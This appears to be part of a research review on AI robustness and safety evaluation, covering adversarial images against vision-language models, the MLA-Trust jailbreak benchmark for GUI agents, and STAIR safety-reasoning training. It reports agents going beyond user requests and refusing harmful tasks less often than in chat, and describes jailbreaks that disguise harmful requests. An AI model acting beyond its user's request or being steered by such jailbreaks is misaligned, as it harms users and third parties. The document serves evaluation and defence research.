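Tests of image classifiers have become more standardised since the 2020 benchmark. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard and explained how to read its scores. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack may lower the score. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the model's actual robustness. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a follow-up to the 2020 benchmark with Yang as fourth author, kept the earlier benchmark's curves and added AutoAttack.

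According to *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), standard evaluations still report accuracy at a single fixed ε. The paper argues for reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε, as Dong's team did in 2019, and computes it from the smallest change that fools the model on each image. It also checks how close each attack comes to finding that smallest change, since a weak attack makes the model look too robust across the whole curve.

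Active defences are harder to compare because they need more than one view of a scene, which a leaderboard for still images cannot provide. REIN-EAD's developers produced its 2025 results using their own simulations and adaptive attacks. A fair comparison with a rival defence would require both teams to use the same simulations and attacks.

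## Safety tests and safety training for large models

Yang's first work on vision-language models used the same kind of attack as the earlier work on face recognition. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes adversarial images made against public models such as CLIP, which matches images with text. The images transferred to larger models such as MiniGPT-4 and could push their answers towards text the attacker chose.

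A year later, *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on 32 tasks, most of which involve no adversarial example. Yang is ninth of 13 authors. One finding is that adding a picture, even an irrelevant one, can make a model more likely to reveal private information from a conversation. Yang is again ninth of 13 authors on an expanded version, *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It reports that Qwen-VL-Plus, a commercial Alibaba model, refused to reveal such information 38% of the time without a picture, 28% with an unrelated picture and 13% with a related one.

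Yang has also co-written work on jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Yang's largest contribution in this area is MLA-Trust, a set of tests for agents.

### How MLA-Trust tests an agent

A GUI agent operates websites or phone apps by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Unlike a chat model, which only produces text, it can mistakenly buy the wrong item or send a private message. Yang and colleagues ran 13 models as agents on 34 tasks, with about 3,300 test cases in total. The tasks involved services such as Amazon, GitHub and Twitter, as well as email and note-taking apps.

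Each model worked inside existing software that turned its text into actions. On websites, SeeAct gave the model a screenshot, the page's underlying structure and a history of earlier actions. The model described the next action in words, and SeeAct matched the description to a button or field and carried it out, repeating this until the task ended. On phones, Mobile-Agent-E divided a goal into smaller steps and kept tips from earlier attempts. The results therefore apply to a model combined with this software and might differ with other software.

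| Dimension | Tasks | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 9 | Finding information in an online shop | Accuracy on seven tasks. On the other two, the share of unclear or contradictory instructions that misled the agent |
| Controllability | 8 | Buying only what the user asked for | Attack success rate, here the share of attempts in which the agent went beyond the request |
| Safety | 9 | Declining to publish an offensive post | Refusal rate, plus a toxicity score on two tasks and an attack success rate on four jailbreak tasks |
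| Privacy | 8 | Declining to look up a celebrity's personal details | Refusal rate |

Simple rules such as keyword matching scored some of the results, and GPT-4 or another classifier scored the rest. Models from the GPT-4 family ranked first and second, which is a reason for some caution about the top of the ranking. A model that refuses everything would also score well on refusal rates, although it would do poorly on the accuracy tasks.

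Even the best agents were unreliable at ordinary work. GPT-4o handled 56% of the shopping tasks correctly and 26% of those that required several apps. In one email task, it did more than the user had asked in 34% of attempts. In 60% of attempts at another, DeepSeek-VL2 acted on wishes the user had not expressed.

The attack success rates on jailbreaks probably measure how often a model attempts a harmful task rather than how often it completes one. MiniCPM-o completed only 4% of the harmless tasks that required several apps, yet its attack success rate on harmful tasks of this kind was 59%.

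### Fewer refusals from agents

The most important experiment compares how often the same models refuse harmful requests in chat and as agents. The team wrote the requests in the same way for both.

| Model | Refusal rate in chat | Refusal rate as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 86.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 57.8% |

The share of harmful requests that GPT-4o did not refuse roughly tripled, from 9.5% in chat to 29.8% as an agent. Its 70.2% refusal rate as an agent is well above its average of about 57% across the nine safety tasks, so the 70.2% must come from only some of those tasks or from a separate set of requests. The comparison is good evidence that a refusal rate measured in chat overstates how often an agent will refuse, but it is weaker as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

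Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to respond more to harmful wording than to harmful actions. Some results fit this. Under jailbreaks, GPT-4o refused 70% of requests for harmful social-media posts but only 45% of requests for unsafe actions in an online shop. Without a jailbreak, however, it refused only 39% of requests to compose a harmful tweet, even though these also ask for harmful wording.

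They also argue that risk builds up over many steps, but they found that refusals dropped sharply as soon as an agent took its first action. This suggests that the change from chat to action matters more than a gradual build-up. The agent software may also contribute to the drop, since it surrounds the user's request with screenshots and instructions about what to do next.

### The ranking of Chinese models

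The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rank above all eight open ones. Four of the open models are Chinese: DeepSeek-VL2 is seventh overall, MiniCPM-o tenth, InternVL2-8B twelfth and Qwen2.5-VL last. Open models from other countries also rank low, with Microsoft's Phi-4 ninth and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, eleventh. So the ranking is poor evidence that a model's country of origin matters.

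The paper's ranking of the open models does not fit its own results. The mismatch is clearest for jailbreaking, where the paper ranks DeepSeek-VL2 sixth and Qwen2.5-VL thirteenth. The table gives the attack success rates on the four jailbreak tasks and their simple average. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Jailbreak rank in the paper | Harmful social posts | Unsafe shopping | Phone recording app | Several apps | Average |
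|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 6 | 36.25% | 40% | 38% | 59% | 43.3% |
| MiniCPM-o | 9 | 39.25% | 44% | 39.25% | 59% | 45.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 12 | 33% | 39% | 36.5% | 43% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13 | 33.25% | 40% | 36.75% | 43% | 38.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL did better than DeepSeek-VL2 on three tasks and equally well on the fourth, so it scores at least as high under any weighting of these rates. By the simple average, InternVL2-8B would be sixth of the 13 models, Qwen2.5-VL seventh and DeepSeek-VL2 tenth.

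Refusal rates do not explain the order either. Qwen2.5-VL refused more often than DeepSeek-VL2 on three of the four tasks. On the shopping task, which has most of the test cases, DeepSeek-VL2 refused 28% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 22%. If every case counted equally, DeepSeek-VL2 would have the higher overall refusal rate, but Qwen2.5-VL would still refuse more often than MiniCPM-o, Phi-4 and Pixtral.

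The paper also ranks Qwen2.5-VL last on the accuracy tasks, although the model's average accuracy of 31% is higher than that of DeepSeek-VL2 (30%), Phi-4 (26%) and MiniCPM-o (26%). Qwen2.5-VL does belong near the bottom for controllability. In the shopping task, for example, it went beyond the request in 40% of attempts, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-VL2.

The paper also has smaller errors. It reports a rate of 33.25% for the task on harmful social posts, which is impossible in a single run of the 50 cases it lists. Its text gives MiniCPM-o a rate of 60%, but the results table lists that rate for DeepSeek-VL2. The scores for individual tasks are more useful than the overall ranks, but small differences between scores mean little.

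Zhang and colleagues got different results when they tested some of the same models in chat. InternVL2-8B ranked tenth of 30 models and scored 78 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. DeepSeek-VL, the predecessor of DeepSeek-VL2, ranked thirteenth and scored 58. The highest-ranked Chinese models had overall scores between 59 and 64, while the top four models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored at least 73.

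Most of these models date from 2024. The leaderboard on Yang and colleagues' project page still lists the same 13 models in the same order. Neither benchmark has known results for Chinese models released in 2026.

### The authors' position on agents

Yang and colleagues call their goal "trustworthy autonomy", meaning that an agent should carry out the user's task faithfully while keeping the risk to the user, the environment and third parties low. They argue that the main concern has moved from "information risk" (harmful text) to "behavior risk" (harmful actions). An agent can make a payment or delete a file before anyone has read its output, while a false sentence in a chat does damage only if somebody believes it or acts on it.

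They recommend that developers borrow from systems engineering and build in security at every stage, from design to daily operation, including ways to monitor and control an agent while it works. They also recommend that researchers look beyond whether an agent can complete a task and study how well it understands the intention behind a request and its context, and whether it keeps the safety alignment of its underlying model. They don't think that further training on data from websites and apps will be enough by itself.

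The refusal results support testing agents separately from chat models. The case for monitoring is plausible but has less evidence behind it, because the team compared agents but did not test a safeguard. Their warning that repeated interaction can lead to uncontrolled "self-evolution" goes beyond the refusal results.

### Training a model to reason about risk

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve how models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Yang is sixth of its ten authors. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to open its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so a jailbreak that gets the model past those first words often gets the rest of the answer too. STAIR trains the model to examine the request in written steps before it answers. The paper uses two text-only models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B.

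The team first trains the model on just under 20,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. About half of the examples concern safety. The model then produces its own training data. For each prompt, it proposes several next steps, continues some of them to a final answer and grades that answer. A search procedure passes the grade back to the steps that led to the answer, so steps that tend to lead to good answers get high values. The team then trains the model to prefer the better of two steps that follow the same earlier reasoning. They repeat the process three times, each time starting from the improved model.

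The grade combines safety S and helpfulness H, both between −1 and 1:

R = S·H + 2S

This equals S(H + 2). Since H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, the reward is positive for every safe answer and negative for every unsafe one. Greater helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one.

| Answer | S | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe refusal | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful and useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
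| Harmful and useful | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The formula ranks the harmful and useful answer last, because working instructions for something dangerous do more damage than instructions that don't work. A reward based on helpfulness alone would rank that answer first. If every answer to an ordinary prompt is fully safe (S = 1), the reward is H + 2, so the search ranks the answers by helpfulness exactly as it would without the safety term.

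### Results and the limits of self-grading

The main safety test was StrongReject, a collection of harmful requests that the team disguised with two jailbreak methods. GPT-4o graded the answers, with 1 as the best score. Llama's score rose from 0.41 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative training method, and Qwen-2-7B's rose from 0.38 to 0.85. Asking the models without this training to reason step by step did not help, so the gain came from the training.

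Extra computation at answer time raised Llama's score to 0.94, level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. With this method, Llama explores several lines of reasoning, and a second model trained on the same search data selects the most promising ones at each step.

Zhang and colleagues also tested other commercial models with the same jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.38, while Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 0.66. All of them scored at least 0.96 when the harmful requests were not disguised. As in MLA-Trust, the results show no clear divide between Chinese and American models.

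The trained models also remained useful. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Llama's answers beat GPT-4's 39% of the time, up from 26% before training. Standard fine-tuning on the same collection of prompts cut that figure to 9%. It is less clear whether STAIR makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest includes such requests alongside harmful ones, but the team reported results only for the harmful half. The trained models still did not refuse every harmful request. Llama refused only 70% of toxic prompts from actual conversations with chatbots, and Qwen-2-7B refused 81%.

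Self-grading saves the cost of human or outside graders, but a model that misses a danger when answering can miss it again when grading, for the same reason. The model rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and labels the answer safe or unsafe. If it wrongly labels a harmful but fully helpful answer as safe, the reward is 3, the highest possible value, instead of −3. The error in the reward is therefore largest for the most dangerous answers, and the next round of training would teach the model to produce more of them.

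Zhang and colleagues say the model's ratings are more reliable because it reasons in depth before grading, but they do not measure how often it grades correctly. A different model assigned the StrongReject scores, which improved in every round. This is some reassurance, but the scores cannot rule out blind spots on kinds of harm that the test leaves out.

### Adding images

STAIR's tests used only text, which may be too easy a test for models that also read images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small Google model on harmful conversations about photos of faces. An automated judge then scored how harmful its answers to unrelated questions were, from 0 to 100. The average was 71 for questions with images and 41 for text alone. The harmful training also used images, which may account for part of the gap.

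Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler form of safety reasoning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Their method, RESA, uses GPT-4o to insert an analysis of the risk before each refusal in existing examples. In a comparison on the same 2,000 safety examples, the added reasoning raised accuracy on basic picture understanding from 66% to 70%, while resistance to jailbreaks stayed close to 99%.

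The best version of RESA raised LLaVA's overall trustworthiness score from 48 to 70 out of 100, the highest of any open model in the comparison. Much of the lead came from also replacing the part of the model that reads images with an adversarially trained one. Without this replacement, RESA scored at most 66, slightly below the 67 from ordinary refusal training. The replacement also made the model worse at understanding pictures, which would be a serious drawback in an agent that has to read a screen. There is no known test of STAIR or RESA in a GUI agent.
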